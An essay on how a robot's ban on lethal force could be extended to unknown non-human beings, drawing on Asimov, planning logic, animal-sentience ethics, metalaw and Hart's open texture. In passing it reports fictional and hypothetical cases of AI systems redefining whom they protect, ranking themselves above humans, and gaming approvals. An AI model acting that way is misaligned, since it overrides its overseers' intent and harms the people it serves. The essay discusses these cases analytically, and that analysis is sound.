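# Extending a robot's ban on lethal force to unknown non-human beings

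## The problem and the parts of a rule on lethal force

A ban on lethal force forbids a robot to kill. The best-known versions protect only human beings. That wording works well enough when everything the robot meets is clearly a person or a thing, but it gives little guidance about an animal, a machine that talks, or a being that nobody considered when writing the rule. Anyone who wants to extend the ban has to word it to cover beings they cannot describe, and then build a machine that can apply that wording to whatever its cameras pick up.

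### Six encounters at a remote station

An invented example helps distinguish the parts of the rule. A survey robot maps the ground and hauls supplies at a remote station. It carries a gun because large animals live nearby. Its operators give it one standing order about the gun, "never use lethal force on a human." Weeks later, they learn that other beings may be nearby, but they do not know how many or what kind. They therefore change the order to "never use lethal force on a human or on anyone else you meet."

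The robot then has six encounters.

1. A human in unfamiliar gear walks towards it. The sealed suit hides the face and most of the body heat.
2. A bear charges a crew member. Only the robot is close enough to stop it, and only with the gun.
3. A swarm of insects settles on the robot's sensors. Clearing them off would kill thousands.
4. A talking machine owned by strangers stands in the way. Its loudspeaker repeats, in good English, a request not to shoot.
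5. An unknown creature, unlike anything in the robot's records, keeps repeating a pattern of movements that looks like a signal.
6. An unidentified object drifts towards the station. It could be debris, a balloon, an animal, or a vehicle with somebody inside. (US fighter jets shot down three unidentified objects over North America in February 2023.)

The original order protects only the human in the suit and whoever may be inside the drifting object. The longer order is harder to interpret. Most English speakers would not call a bear or an insect "anyone", but they would probably hesitate over the talking machine and the signalling creature. The operators added the phrase because they did not know who was out there, and now the robot has to answer that question.

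All six are third parties, meaning that they are present but belong neither to the robot's own side nor to a known adversary. (The figure in the suit is not a third party if it turns out to be a crew member with new equipment.) A rule is too narrow, or under-inclusive, when it leaves out cases that its purpose covers. If the operators wanted to spare any being with a mind, and the creature has one, "human" is too narrow because it leaves the creature out. A rule is too broad, or over-inclusive, when it includes cases that its purpose does not cover. "Anything alive" would probably be too broad for these operators, since the robot could then neither clean its sensors nor stop the bear. A rule can also be too narrow and too broad at once. "Anything that talks" leaves out the creature but includes a recorded announcement. All of these judgments depend on the rule's purpose, which the operators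 never stated.

### What the order leaves unsaid

The operators' sentence covers two of the six things a workable rule has to settle. The robot's software will determine the other four, whether or not anyone thinks about them.

The protected class is the set of beings against which the rule forbids lethal force. At the station, this class at first included only humans, then grew to include "anyone else", a group with no stated limits.

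The prohibited act is what the robot may not do to the beings the rule protects. A ban on "lethal force" still allows the robot to shove a stranger off the path. The term doesn't fit the talking machine well, because people disagree about whether a machine can be killed, and a machine with a backup copy may lose very little if someone shoots it.

Exceptions are the cases in which the robot may use lethal force on a protected being. The order contains none. While the protected class is "human", the robot needs no exception to use lethal force on the bear. If the class also includes animals, the robot has to stand by as the bear reaches the crew member, unless the order has an exception for defending people.

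Recognition is the step in which the robot decides whether its sensor readings match the terms of the rule. If the robot identifies people by their body heat, it will fail to recognize someone in a sealed suit that hides that heat, and so may use lethal force against a person the rule covers.

The default is what the rule permits or forbids when a target fits no listed category. A programmer could turn the original order into code that holds fire if the target is human. The robot may then shoot anything it fails to recognise as human. The programmer could instead write code that holds fire unless the target is on a short list of permitted targets, such as charging bears. Both programs are fair readings of the English sentence, but only the first lets the robot shoot the signalling creature.

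Authority covers who may decide a doubtful case and who may amend the rule. The operators used their authority to amend the rule when they added a phrase, but they did not settle whether the robot may decide on its own that the creature counts as "anyone" or must call the station first. They also did not settle what it should do if the radio fails.

Recognition and default are easy to confuse because in both cases the robot cannot identify what it is looking at. The figure in the suit belongs to a listed kind, and a closer look or a spoken challenge may well show which one. The signalling creature belongs to no listed kind, so the robot will not find a match even with an excellent view and precise measurements. It needs a default, or a person with the authority to extend the list. The drifting object is difficult because the robot cannot tell at a distance whether it is of a listed kind.

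The creature belongs to an unanticipated category, a kind of thing that the rule's writers did not have in mind, so the rule neither includes nor excludes it on purpose. An unknown unknown is a possibility that nobody has thought of, as opposed to a known question that lacks an answer. Once the operators hear that others may be nearby, "who are they?" is a known question, but it may never have occurred to them that one of the others might be a machine or something without a recognisable body. Nobody can give an example of their own unknown unknowns, because writing one down turns it into a known question. The six encounters are therefore a slightly unfair sample, because they contain only surprises that somebody could imagine in advance.

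### Asimov's robots and the word "human"

The science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov worked on this problem for more than forty years. Clarke (1993) reports in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, a study for computing professionals, that Asimov drew up three laws with the editor John W. Campbell in 1940 and first published them in the story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, by doing nothing, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human orders, and the Third requires it to protect itself, in each case unless this conflicts with a law above it.

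The First Law is broader than the station's order. It prohibits injury of any kind and adds a duty to rescue, so the robot must stop the bear. But Lin, Bekey and Abney (2008) point out in *Autonomous Military Robotics*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research, that a robot with this duty might have to intervene constantly against small risks and never get to its own work. In one story Asimov removed the duty, which created a new loophole. A robot could let go of a heavy weight above a person, knowing that it was quick enough to catch the weight, and then not catch it.

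He had more trouble with the protected class. Clarke notes that a designer could define "human" for a robot by skin colour, height or accent, and so steer what the robot does without changing the laws. In the novel *Robots and Empire* (1985), the people of the planet Solaria have done this. According to Fandom's *R. Landaree*, a robot overseer there attacks two visitors, one of them a man, with a whip and a blaster because she accepts as human only those who speak with a Solarian accent. The Solarians wanted to protect themselves, but their definition tests only for an accent. One visitor sees at once that this endangers them too, since any of them might slip in their pronunciation, according to the plot summary in Fandom's *Robots and Empire*. Singer (2009), in *Isaac Asimov's Laws of Robotics Are Wrong*, draws the political lesson from a story of this type, in which the robots obey every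 law and still commit genocide.

In "...That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), robots reason their way to a new definition of a human being, without anyone tampering with the old one. A manufacturer needs robots that can tell a responsible person's orders from a fool's, and it lets two of them, George Nine and George Ten, work out how. They conclude that they should obey whoever is fittest in mind, character and knowledge, regardless of bodily form. This test would serve the signalling creature well. But when the two robots apply it to each other, each concludes that the other is a human being, and a fitter one than the rest. The protected class now includes robots, and they rank above the people it was meant to protect.

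The robots in *Robots and Empire* answer the Solarian trick by defining human beings as all members of the species *Homo sapiens*. This closes the loophole about accents but excludes all other beings. Clarke complains that the laws are written from an explicitly human standpoint, with no place for plants, animals or intelligent life that people have yet to discover. Other rules in the same fictional universe cover much more. Asimov's planet Gaia follows a rule against harming life, and in the sequels that Gregory Benford, Greg Bear and David Brin wrote after his death, a faction of robots argues for a law against harming sentience. The first rule would protect the creature if it is alive, and the second would if it is sentient. The first also protects the insects, and the second may.

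Asimov also anticipated the problem of the drifting object. A detective in *The Naked Sun* (1957) imagines a warship with no crew, run by a robot brain. The brain could assume that every other ship was also empty, and so destroy crewed ships without knowingly breaking the First Law. The rule defines the protected class correctly here, but the brain fails because of what it assumes by default about the contents of an unfamiliar object.

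Clarke concludes that the stories, taken together, disprove the idea they began with, and that no set of rules can reliably constrain a robot. That goes further than the evidence. Asimov needed plots, and he was glad that the laws were ambiguous enough to supply them. The stories show that certain failures are possible, but not how common they would be. Clarke's practical worry about amendment is better founded. A robot's values may be spread across its whole system rather than held in one replaceable module, so people whose own values later change may find the robot's hard to update. The station's operators assumed they could extend the rule by adding "or on anyone else you meet" in one place.

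### Putting harm into logic

In *The First Law of Robotics* (1994), the University of Washington computer scientists Weld and Etzioni tried to turn the First Law into something a program could check. They worked with planners, which are programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. In one of their examples, a construction robot fills a pothole but leaves a steamroller and an oil slick on a busy road. In another, a software agent told to free some disk space deletes irreplaceable files.

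They proposed two kinds of constraint. The strong one is `dont-disturb(C)`, where C is a logical sentence about the world. Let W₀ describe the world at the start and Wⱼ the world after the plan's j-th action. A plan of n actions satisfies the constraint if, for every j from 1 to n and every way θ of filling in the variables of C:

if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

(The sign ⊨ means "entails".) Any instance of C that holds at the start must still hold after every step. The agent must not add violations, but it need not repair existing ones. The weak constraint, `restore(C)`, applies only at the end of the plan, and only where the goal does not require otherwise. Weld and Etzioni strictly rank `dont-disturb` above the user's goal and the goal above `restore`.

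Before adding an action, the planner compares each of the action's effects with each `dont-disturb` constraint and computes the condition under which they clash. If they can clash, the planner has four options. It can accept the action if the effect was already true at the start. If the effect is conditional, it can make sure that the condition fails. It can remove the clash another way, such as by copying a file to tape before deleting it. Otherwise, it must refuse the action and look for another plan.

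The station's first order goes into this notation easily:

`dont-disturb(alive(x) ∨ ¬human(x))`

In words, every x is either alive or not human, and the robot must not make that false. Suppose the planner evaluates shooting a target k. The shot would kill k, so the clash condition is `human(k)`. If k is human, the robot cannot change that, so it must refuse to shoot to kill. If k is the bear or the signalling creature, there is no clash, and the planner approves the shot.

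This happens because Weld and Etzioni explicitly assume that their agent has complete and correct information about the initial state of the world. For every object, `human` is therefore either true or false, and the robot can never be unsure. Planners of this type ordinarily treat a fact missing from the model as false, so the robot is permitted to fire by default, although no one chose that default. Shortening the constraint to `dont-disturb(alive(x))` would protect the creature, but it would also protect the insects and the bear. Because `dont-disturb` outranks every goal, an order to defend the crew would not release the robot from the constraint.

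Weld and Etzioni did not claim to have found the right formalisation. They list weakening the complete-information assumption among their most important open problems. They also considered agents that prevent harm caused by others, as the second half of the First Law requires, and foresaw that such an agent could neglect useful work because it spends all its time looking for dangers to avert.

### Whether the robot can do its part

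Lin and colleagues suggest that perhaps the biggest difficulty lies in what Weld and Etzioni assume. A designer of rule-based robots has to ensure that the robot recognises the situations to which a rule applies and has the information to apply it properly. For example, a robot under the First Law that saw a surgeon holding a knife over a wounded soldier would need to know a good deal about medicine and human intentions before it left the surgeon alone. Lin and colleagues add that no code of conduct anticipates every situation soldiers will meet, and that armies leave the rest to the soldier's judgment. In their view, whether to leave those situations to a machine is a policy question.

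Singer quotes two practising roboticists who were blunter. Rodney Brooks of iRobot said his robots do not follow Asimov's laws because he cannot build the laws into them. Daniel Wilson objected that the laws are in English and asked how anyone would program that. Wilson's objection is weaker now that language models can follow instructions in plain English.

In 2009 the roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods made the most thorough objection. They argued that robots cannot recognise humans infallibly, read their intentions, or interpret a scene reliably. Many robots that seemed to recognise people were responding to heat and motion, cues that work only in constrained settings. Software is now far better at finding people in images, but such cues still fail in cases like the figure in the sealed suit. Murphy and Woods's more general point, that a robot cannot tell whether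 its model of the world matches the world it is in, also still applies.

They thought it a more serious fault that Asimov's law makes the robot responsible for safety. In law a robot is a product, and its owner or manufacturer is liable for what it does. After an accident, people look for whoever set the machine up wrongly or failed to stop it. Murphy and Woods therefore addressed their own first law to people, who may not deploy a robot unless the robot and the humans working with it together meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Another of their laws requires a smooth transfer of control between robot and human when something disrupts the work. They also held that designers must prepare for disturbances they can't specifically predict, because some disturbance is almost certain to come. At the station, this makes the operators responsible. They did not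 have to foresee the creature, but they knew that something unfamiliar might turn up, and they sent out an armed robot without arranging who would take over when it did.

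## Who is protected: species, capacities, agreements and conduct

The station's operators are responsible for what the robot does with its gun, so they have to tell it whom to spare, which the phrase "anyone else you meet" does not do. They could define the protected class by species, mental capacity, agreement or conduct. Each definition requires the robot to look for something different, and no two lead to the same result in all six encounters.

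### Four definitions and six encounters

A definition by species protects every member of *Homo sapiens* and nothing else. A DNA sample would settle nearly every case, but the robot can't take one before deciding whether to fire. Instead, it checks for a human outline, gait or voice, or for body heat.

A definition by capacity protects any being that has a certain mental ability. Most proposals choose either sentience (the ability to have experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain) or some form of reason or agency (the ability to weigh reasons and act on them). No sensor detects either one directly, so the robot has to infer them from anatomy and behaviour, both of which may be unfamiliar.

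A definition by agreement protects the members of any group that has exchanged a promise not to kill. The robot only checks for a credential, such as a transponder code or the right answer to a radio call, so the definition doesn't require a theory of minds or bodies.

A definition by conduct protects everyone who is not attacking. The law of armed conflict treats civilians roughly this way, since they lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. The robot has to recognise an attack, which means judging where a movement will end and sometimes what it is for. (Armed forces have criteria for this, under the names hostile act and hostile intent.)

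| Encounter | Human species | Sentience | Reason or agency | Agreement | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human in unfamiliar gear | Protected | Protected | Protected | Only if their group is a party | Protected |
| Charging bear | Not protected | Protected | Probably not | Not protected | Not while it charges |
| Insects on the sensors | Not protected | Perhaps | Not protected | Not protected | Protected, unless blocking a sensor is an attack |
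| Talking machine | Not protected | Unknown | Perhaps | Only if its owners are a party | Protected |
| Signalling creature | Not protected | Probably | Perhaps | Not yet | Protected |
| Drifting object | Only if a human is inside | Only if it is, or carries, a sentient being | Only if it is, or carries, a reasoning being | Only if it gives a known code | Protected, unless its approach is an attack |

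The human in the suit is well protected under every definition except agreement, which gives no protection to a stranger whose group has promised nothing. The signalling creature is best protected under conduct, because its mind doesn't matter there. But conduct determines only when a being loses protection, not which beings had it to begin with. A robot that relied on conduct alone would have to spare everything that wasn't attacking, including rocks. The operators would have to combine conduct with one of the other definitions, and most of the philosophical argument is about which one.

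### Loyalty to one's own species

The philosopher Bernard Williams defended protecting humans alone in a late lecture, "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out and supports his argument. Williams thinks that nothing matters from the standpoint of the universe, because the universe has no standpoint. Things matter to someone, and human beings matter to human beings. A critic may reply that sentience or rationality is a better reason to spare a creature than its species. Williams asks why. If the critic answers that people value those properties, the same defense works for being human, which people also value. If the critic answers that the properties are simply better, the critic is assuming the cosmic scale of importance that Williams rejects.

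Williams then imagines aliens who are wiser and better than humans and conclude that the world would improve without human prejudices, or without humans. Someone who ranks beings by their mental capacities seems to have no ground for resisting them. Williams would resist out of loyalty to his species, much as an ethnic group might resist absorption by another. The philosopher Peter Singer (not the Singer who wrote about Asimov's laws) accepts this consequence of ranking by capacities. He thinks it far-fetched that a fair and well-informed judge could see no other way to avoid far greater misery, but he would side with a judge who did.

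The bioethicist Julian Savulescu calls the species boundary arbitrary. He imagines people discovering that half the population has a body chemistry based on silicon instead of carbon, and expects that nobody would much mind. Grau agrees, but he thinks this only shows that the biological concept of a species carries no moral weight. Williams had in mind an everyday idea of our own kind, which is older than genetics and would include the silicon-based people. This reply defends Williams's view but makes the robot harder to design. A DNA test would wrongly exclude half the population, so the robot would have to follow the way people respond to one another, which nobody has written down.

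McMahan makes the most important reply for a ban on killing in *Bernard Williams*, a memoir of his doctoral supervisor. A parent has a much stronger reason to rescue her own child than a stranger's, but it doesn't follow that she has a weaker reason not to kill the stranger's child. The same goes for species, if sharing one is a special relation at all. Partiality may justify sending the robot to help a crew member before the creature, but it barely weakens the reason not to shoot the creature. McMahan also ranks shared species among the weakest special relations, alongside shared race and far weaker than parenthood.

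His point about helping and killing looks right, even for someone who gives the species bond more weight than he does. Williams gives the operators a respectable reason to care especially about humans, but much less support for an order that lets the robot shoot anything else. Grau might not object, since he thinks being human can matter morally but allows that some non-humans may matter as much or more.

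### Why no test settles who is a person

Many people would rather protect "persons" than humans, because the word seems to leave room for non-human beings. Sapontzis (1981), in *A Critique of Personhood*, argues that it conflates two ideas. One describes a living, embodied creature that has feelings, starts its own actions and forms ideas about the world. The other is the status of someone whose life and interests others must respect.

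Sapontzis thinks that in ordinary use the word "person" describes all human beings and nothing else, and that a human body counts for as much as intelligence. A newborn baby qualifies, while a dog never does, however clever it is. He dismisses counterexamples from science fiction too quickly, saying that Mr Spock is in effect a strange-looking man and that nobody considers a space spider a person. Vernor Vinge's novel *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999) is full of intelligent spiders who are hard to think of as anything but people.

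His reason for setting such cases aside is more useful. People developed the word for ordinary experience, so an extraordinary case calls for a decision and not a discovery, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam had put it. Even a complete description of a creature doesn't establish the status by logic alone, because somebody has to add a moral premise.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky took this further in 2008, starting with the word "poison". The word groups substances by what they do to a human body, so nobody can tell just by looking that hemlock is poisonous and carrots are not. Someone could still find out by giving a person the substance and seeing whether they die. Now suppose that one poison destroys a kidney, and another destroys most of the brain but leaves the body breathing. Most people would call only the second one lethal, because they care more about brains than kidneys. If the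 brain damage is severe but incomplete, people disagree about whether the victim is still alive as a person, and they could keep disagreeing even if doctors agreed on every fact about the brain.

Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. People can check an ordinary category by using it to predict things. For example, a word for purple egg-shaped objects is useful if those objects are nearly always flexible. "Person", by contrast, marks whom it would be murder to kill. An experiment can show that a chimpanzee recognises itself in a mirror, but not whether that ability makes it a person.

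The argument implies a problem for a machine that learns from examples. Yudkowsky imagines training one to recognise paperclips by showing it paperclips and near misses such as staples. It sorts new examples just as its designer would, so she tells it to make as many paperclips as it can, and it fills the world with paperclips the size of molecules. She would have decided that these weren't real paperclips if she had thought of them, but she hadn't, so none of the training examples ruled them out.

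The station's robot could go wrong in the same way. Suppose its makers train it on thousands of people in every sort of clothing, along with bears, statues and shop dummies. "Moves and has a human shape" fits all the examples, and "moves and communicates" may too. The two concepts differ only on cases like the signalling creature, so more photographs of people and dummies won't show which one the robot has learned. Today's language models start from a better position than the learner Yudkowsky described, because their training text includes a great deal of writing about aliens, animals and machines. But the writers disagreed with one another, and they too could write only about what they had imagined.

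A machine that asks a person before acting can still make mistakes. In response to the proposal "ask me what is or isn't a paperclip, and see if I say yes", Yudkowsky suggests looking at "ask", "me" and "say yes". Each is another category whose boundary a machine can get wrong. At the station, the robot might radio for permission to clear an obstruction and get a yes from someone who doesn't know that the obstruction is signalling. It might mistake another voice on the right frequency for the operator's. It might also count a yes that it got by asking forty times.

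This objection is strong against a system whose goal is to get as many approvals as possible and which is cleverer than the person it asks. But a survey robot that sends its pictures to the station, waits, and gains nothing from either answer has no incentive to cheat, so asking seems sensible. Even then, the operators may know no more about the creature than the robot does, and they will have to make the decision that Sapontzis describes. Yudkowsky mentions one cautious option, which is to treat any being that might be a person as a person.

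### How much evidence of sentience is enough

Operators who choose sentience as the moral basis for protection still have to act without knowing which beings are sentient. The philosopher Jonathan Birch offers a procedure for this in *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). In *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, he replaces the question "is it sentient?" with one that people can answer in the meantime: is the being a sentience candidate, an investigation priority, or neither?

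A being counts as a candidate if the evidence points to a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is detailed enough to work out what might harm the being and which precautions would help. A being that falls short of this but deserves further research is an investigation priority.

Once something is a candidate, Birch thinks it negligent not to consider precautions. Under his "PARC tests", a precaution is proportionate if it is permissible in principle, adequate to the risk, reasonably necessary, and consistent with how people handle comparable cases. Candidacy therefore requires much less than a ban on killing. If the insects are candidates, the operators have to consider whether the robot could blow them off its sensors unharmed. An order never to clear the sensors would probably fail the reasonable necessity test.

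In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the philosopher Jeff Sebo asks for less evidence. He would give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of mattering. In an earlier paper with the philosopher Robert Long, he took one chance in a thousand as enough. Suppose that 5,000 insects have settled on the sensors and that each has that chance of being sentient. The expected number of sentient insects is

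5,000 × 0.001 = 5

That average is a little misleading. If the insects all belong to one species, probably either all are sentient or none are. The robot then has a 99.9% chance of killing nothing sentient and a 0.1% chance of killing 5,000 sentient beings, and people who worry more about large losses will not treat that as equivalent to the certain loss of five. A one-in-a-thousand chance of sentience may also be too low for insects. In 2024, Birch and Sebo helped organise a declaration on animal consciousness whose signatories found a realistic possibility of conscious experience in insects.

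The signalling creature passes Sebo's test easily. It may also meet Birch's first condition, but the second is harder to meet because nobody knows what hurts or calms it. Until someone has studied it, it might be only an investigation priority, which is little help if the robot has a minute to decide. This gap may matter less for lethal force, since one can guess that a bullet would harm the creature without knowing anything else about its welfare. The talking machine's plea for its life is weak evidence of sentience, because a system trained on human writing can produce a convincing plea whether or not it feels anything. It would still be hard to show that the machine's chance of being sentient is below one in a thousand.

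Lakhany, in a commentary on Birch's book, argues that the procedure can't be both neutral and useful. Birch accepts that reasonable people can believe in biopsychism, the view that every living organism is conscious. If that possibility is enough, every plant and microbe is a candidate, and the robot can't drive over moss. Birch excludes plants by requiring further evidence, but Lakhany sees that requirement as a theoretical commitment about consciousness. The objection seems fair, but the operators can accept a rule that isn't neutral as long as they know it isn't.

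Zuradzki wants a better justification, specific to each field, for Birch's priority on not overlooking sentient beings. The field matters because wrongly crediting something with feelings can do very different amounts of harm. At the station, making that mistake about the insects leaves the operators with a dirty lens, while making it about a runaway vehicle could lead the robot to let the vehicle roll into a crew member and kill them.

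Both procedures also take time, because people have to collect evidence and argue about what is proportionate. A robot facing an unknown being can only apply what they have already decided.

### Agreements with strangers

The American lawyer Andrew Haley asked what law could hold between humans and unknown beings. He called it "metalaw" and presented it at a 1956 congress on space flight in Rome. According to Time, he reasoned that the golden rule, which tells people to treat others as they would like to be treated, may not work with a being of a different kind. People should instead treat such beings as those beings wish.

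Haley had practical reasons for raising the subject. *Making Outer Space Legal* (2025), a history that has not yet been peer reviewed, connects metalaw to the Cold War. American satellites would have to fly over other countries, and talk of other intelligent beings helped Haley argue for limits on national sovereignty in space.

In 1970 the Austrian jurist Ernst Fasan set out metalaw as eleven rules in order of priority. Freitas (1977), in *The Legal Rights of Extraterrestrials*, lists the rules along with Fasan's assumptions that the extraterrestrials are alive, intelligent and physically detectable, and have a will to live. In effect, these assumptions define a protected class that includes the signalling creature if it is intelligent, but excludes the insects and probably the talking machine.

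Several of Fasan's rules bear on lethal force. No race has to obey a rule when obeying would amount to suicide. All intelligent races have equal rights in principle. Each must avoid harming others and may defend itself against harm. Whoever causes damage must repair it, which is impossible after a death. Helping another race comes last, as an ethical principle without legal force, so Fasan imposes no legal duty of rescue like the one in Asimov's First Law.

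All this is hard to apply when nobody knows what the strangers want. Haley set two conditions for landing on an inhabited world: the landing must injure neither side, and the inhabitants must first have invited the visitors. He thought it better to destroy mankind than to break these conditions. They require visitors to keep away until the two sides can talk, but the robot can do that only if the strangers keep away as well. Freitas, in *Xenology* (1979), notes that people may have to interact with a society to learn its wishes, and may damage it by doing so. He also reports that the space lawyer George Robinson asked who decides what counts as an injury. The standard is still a human one if humans decide, but humans lose their say if the aliens do.

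In *Metalaw*, the criminal lawyer and judge Bohlander thinks Haley's rule defeats itself. If each side must treat the other as the other wishes, each must give in to demands the other had no right to make. He adapts an example in which humans and aliens win a war together and the aliens, by custom, enslave and eat the losers. The rule might require the humans to join in. But the humans could reply that they do not want to, and the same rule would then forbid the aliens to insist, with no higher authority to settle the matter. Bohlander also worries that Fasan's right of self-defence, combined with another rule that ranks preserving one race above developing another, might justify extermination.

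He allows that the commands cancel out only where the two sides want different things, and both may want a ban on killing. The robot has to assume only that the creature would rather not die, which is a far smaller guess than metalaw as a whole requires. Fasan's premise that such beings have a will to live supplies that assumption. It could be wrong about some of them, such as a machine with good backups or a member of a colony that treats its individuals as expendable.

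Some writers wanted a test for which beings metalaw could cover. According to *Xenology*, Bueckling held in 1960 that it could apply only to beings capable of free moral decisions. He gave insects as an example of creatures that are not, and assigned mankind the status of overseer towards them. His test makes protection depend on capacity again, and it is hard to meet, since the robot would have to see the creature make a moral choice before sparing it. Without such a test, a being that can't promise anything, such as an animal or a baby, still has to rely on somebody else to include it in the agreement.

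### Animals in the law of war

States already have agreements about whom their soldiers may kill, and animals show how these agreements apply to beings that are not party to them. The main treaty, the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), divides people broadly into combatants and civilians, and objects into military objectives and civilian objects. Animals have no class of their own. *Animals in the International Law of Armed Conflict* (2022), edited by Anne Peters, Jérôme de Hemptinne and Robert Kolb, examines this gap.

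In practice, animals are treated as objects. An army's pack mule can be a military objective because of how the army uses it. A farmer's herd is civilian property, and the Protocol forbids armies to destroy livestock in order to deprive civilians of food. Wild animals benefit from its ban on widespread, long-term and severe damage to the natural environment. These provisions mostly protect animals for the sake of owners, civilians who need food, or the environment as a whole, so a soldier who shot a single wild bear would probably not violate any of them.

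An unknown creature would be surprisingly well protected under this scheme. The Protocol defines a civilian as a person who belongs to none of the listed categories of fighters, so the first question is again whether the creature is a person. If it isn't, it counts as an object, but armies may not deliberately attack civilian objects. This is more protection than the station's original order gave it, but it is less secure than a civilian's, because an object can become a target if it becomes useful to the enemy, even if it has done nothing itself.

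National law might be harsher. Freitas found that American law in the 1970s defined an animal as any living being, other than a human, that can move voluntarily. An alien visitor would therefore count as a wild animal until someone proved otherwise, and hunters might be free to kill it.

Bohlander observes that the law of armed conflict grew out of fighting among humans, to limit damage within one species. He asks whether its bans on genocide and extermination would still hold if a ship carrying most of another species arrived and humans could escape slavery or extinction only by breaking them. There is no agreed answer to this question.

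### The bear and the defence of others

Even if the protected class includes bears, most people would let the robot shoot a charging bear. They would give different reasons for this exception, and the reason the operators choose will determine the outcome of other cases.

The bear's guilt can't be the reason, since a bear does not know that it is doing wrong. Sapontzis wants moral status to depend on character, not species. In his view, a guide dog deserves respect and a man who robs the blind does not. But the bear has no bad character either. To apply this standard, a robot would also have to know a stranger's life history, and it might conclude that the thief has no right to life.

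In philosophy, an innocent threat is a being that endangers someone without being at fault. In Robert Nozick's standard example, from 1974, somebody has thrown a man down a well, and the man will crush you at the bottom unless you destroy him with a ray gun as he falls. Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in 1991 that you may kill him, because he would otherwise violate your right not to be killed, whether or not he is to blame. In her view, other people may also kill him to save you. Michael Otsuka disagreed in 1994, arguing that the falling man is no more responsible for your danger than a bystander, and that you may not kill a bystander to save yourself. McMahan's work on self-defence also ties the loss of protection to responsibility. If Otsuka and McMahan are right, the bear keeps whatever claim it has not to be killed.

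The robot might still be right to shoot the bear to save the crew member, because a human's death is worse than a bear's. Someone who bases protection on capacities could point to the plans and relationships she would lose. Williams could add that she is one of us. McMahan's distinction between helping and killing limits Williams's reason, because loyalty strengthens the case for protecting her but doesn't weaken the reason not to kill the bear. The case for shooting therefore depends mainly on the bear's life mattering less than hers.

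The signalling creature might charge, perhaps because the robot has frightened it. If its mind is much like a human's, its death would be no less bad than the crew member's, and only an argument like Thomson's could justify shooting it. If two such creatures charge together, a comparison of losses counts against shooting. Operators who justified shooting the bear by saying that animals matter less have no guidance here. Those who justified it by the threat the bear posed can give the same answer for the creature, but they must accept that a frightened and blameless being may die.

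Both reasons require the robot to use no more force than it needs. Freitas proposes the same limit for dangerous visitors: just enough force to restrain them. The robot can follow this limit more strictly than a human guard can, because it has no life to lose. It can stand in the bear's way or wait to see whether the charge is a bluff, as many are. In the encounter described, only the gun will work, but the robot would have to determine that itself.

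Such an exception might read: "You may use lethal force on an attacker of any kind if a crew member would otherwise die or suffer grave injury and nothing less will stop the attack." This covers the bear but not the insects, the machine that stands in the way or the creature that is only signalling.

The exception also covers defending a "crew member", not every "protected being". If a crew member attacked the signalling creature for no reason, the order as written would forbid the robot to shoot him. An exception covering every protected being would allow it, and few operators would send out a robot on those terms. McMahan's distinction offers these operators some support, because they are being partial about whom the robot defends, where partiality is easiest to justify, and the robot is still forbidden to kill the creature.

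## Why fixed wording comes out too narrow or too broad

The operators write both the ban and its exception for a charging attacker before the encounter, and the robot has to apply that wording to whatever it meets. Lawyers and philosophers have argued for about eighty years over why fixed wording sometimes gives the wrong result, and their favourite example is a sign at a park gate.

### Open texture

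In 1945 the philosopher Friedrich Waismann asked what people should call a cat that grew to a gigantic size, or that came back to life after it died. They could call it a new species, or a cat with extraordinary properties. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle which, because the people who use the word have never had to deal with such an animal. Waismann called this feature of words open texture. Zeifert notes in *Rethinking Hart* that Waismann's examples, which also include a disappearing friend and radioactive gold, were extravagant. One that suits the station well is the question of whether a being that looks, speaks and behaves like a man, but is only a span tall (about nine inches), is a man.

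Open texture differs from vagueness. "Pink" is vague because people already disagree about where it ends, and a colour chart could settle that. "Gold" isn't vague in daily use, but Waismann imagined a substance that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation. Chemists could then rewrite the definition to account for the radiation, but another unforeseen discovery could raise the same problem. In *Open Texture*, Margalit summarises the argument that no set of rules can determine how a term applies in all possible situations, because nobody can envisage them all.

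Ben-Yami (2025) criticizes Waismann for not properly separating questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. Someone may hesitate to call the gigantic creature a cat because they haven't examined it closely, or because even a thorough examination wouldn't settle whether the word "cat" applies. Similarly, a closer look may identify the figure in the sealed suit, but it wouldn't settle whether the ban's wording covers the signalling creature.

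The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made the same problem central to the study of law. In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it's less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates and toy cars. Hart called the clear cases the rule's core and the doubtful ones its penumbra. He thought a judge can't deduce the answer to a doubtful case from the words and has to decide what the rule ought to cover. He also thought that some of his contemporaries exaggerated how often this happens, because they spent their time on the hard cases that reach appeal courts. The six encounters at the station are also a selection of hard cases, since most of what a survey robot meets is rocks and crew.

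A judge who pretends that past cases supply the answer can rule badly. Pomona College's *Philosophy of Law Fall 2020* (2020), a set of course notes, supposes that every past case concerned something that runs on land, has four wheels and can carry a person. A judge who uses those features to decide what is banned will ban wheelchairs and allow helicopters.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two reasons why rule-makers leave such gaps. They don't know which combinations of facts will turn up, so they haven't decided what they want in those circumstances. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park quiet has not considered whether quiet matters more than a child's enjoyment of an electric toy car. Similarly, the station's operators can't find the right word to deal with the signalling creature because they haven't yet decided what they want.

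### Whether purpose can settle it

Lon Fuller, who argued against Hart in the same journal, held that even the clear cases depend on more than words. He took Hart to believe that a word such as "vehicle" has a "core of meaning" that stays much the same in every context. He asked what Hart would do about patriots who want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Fuller argued that we can't know whether the rule against vehicles forbids this without asking what the rule is for.

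Fuller also imagined a rule against sleeping in a railway station, which he took to be aimed at people who would otherwise live there. One man falls asleep in his seat while waiting for a delayed train. Another has settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but hasn't fallen asleep yet. Read literally, the rule applies only to the traveller, but Fuller thought that a sensible judge would apply it only to the man with the blanket.

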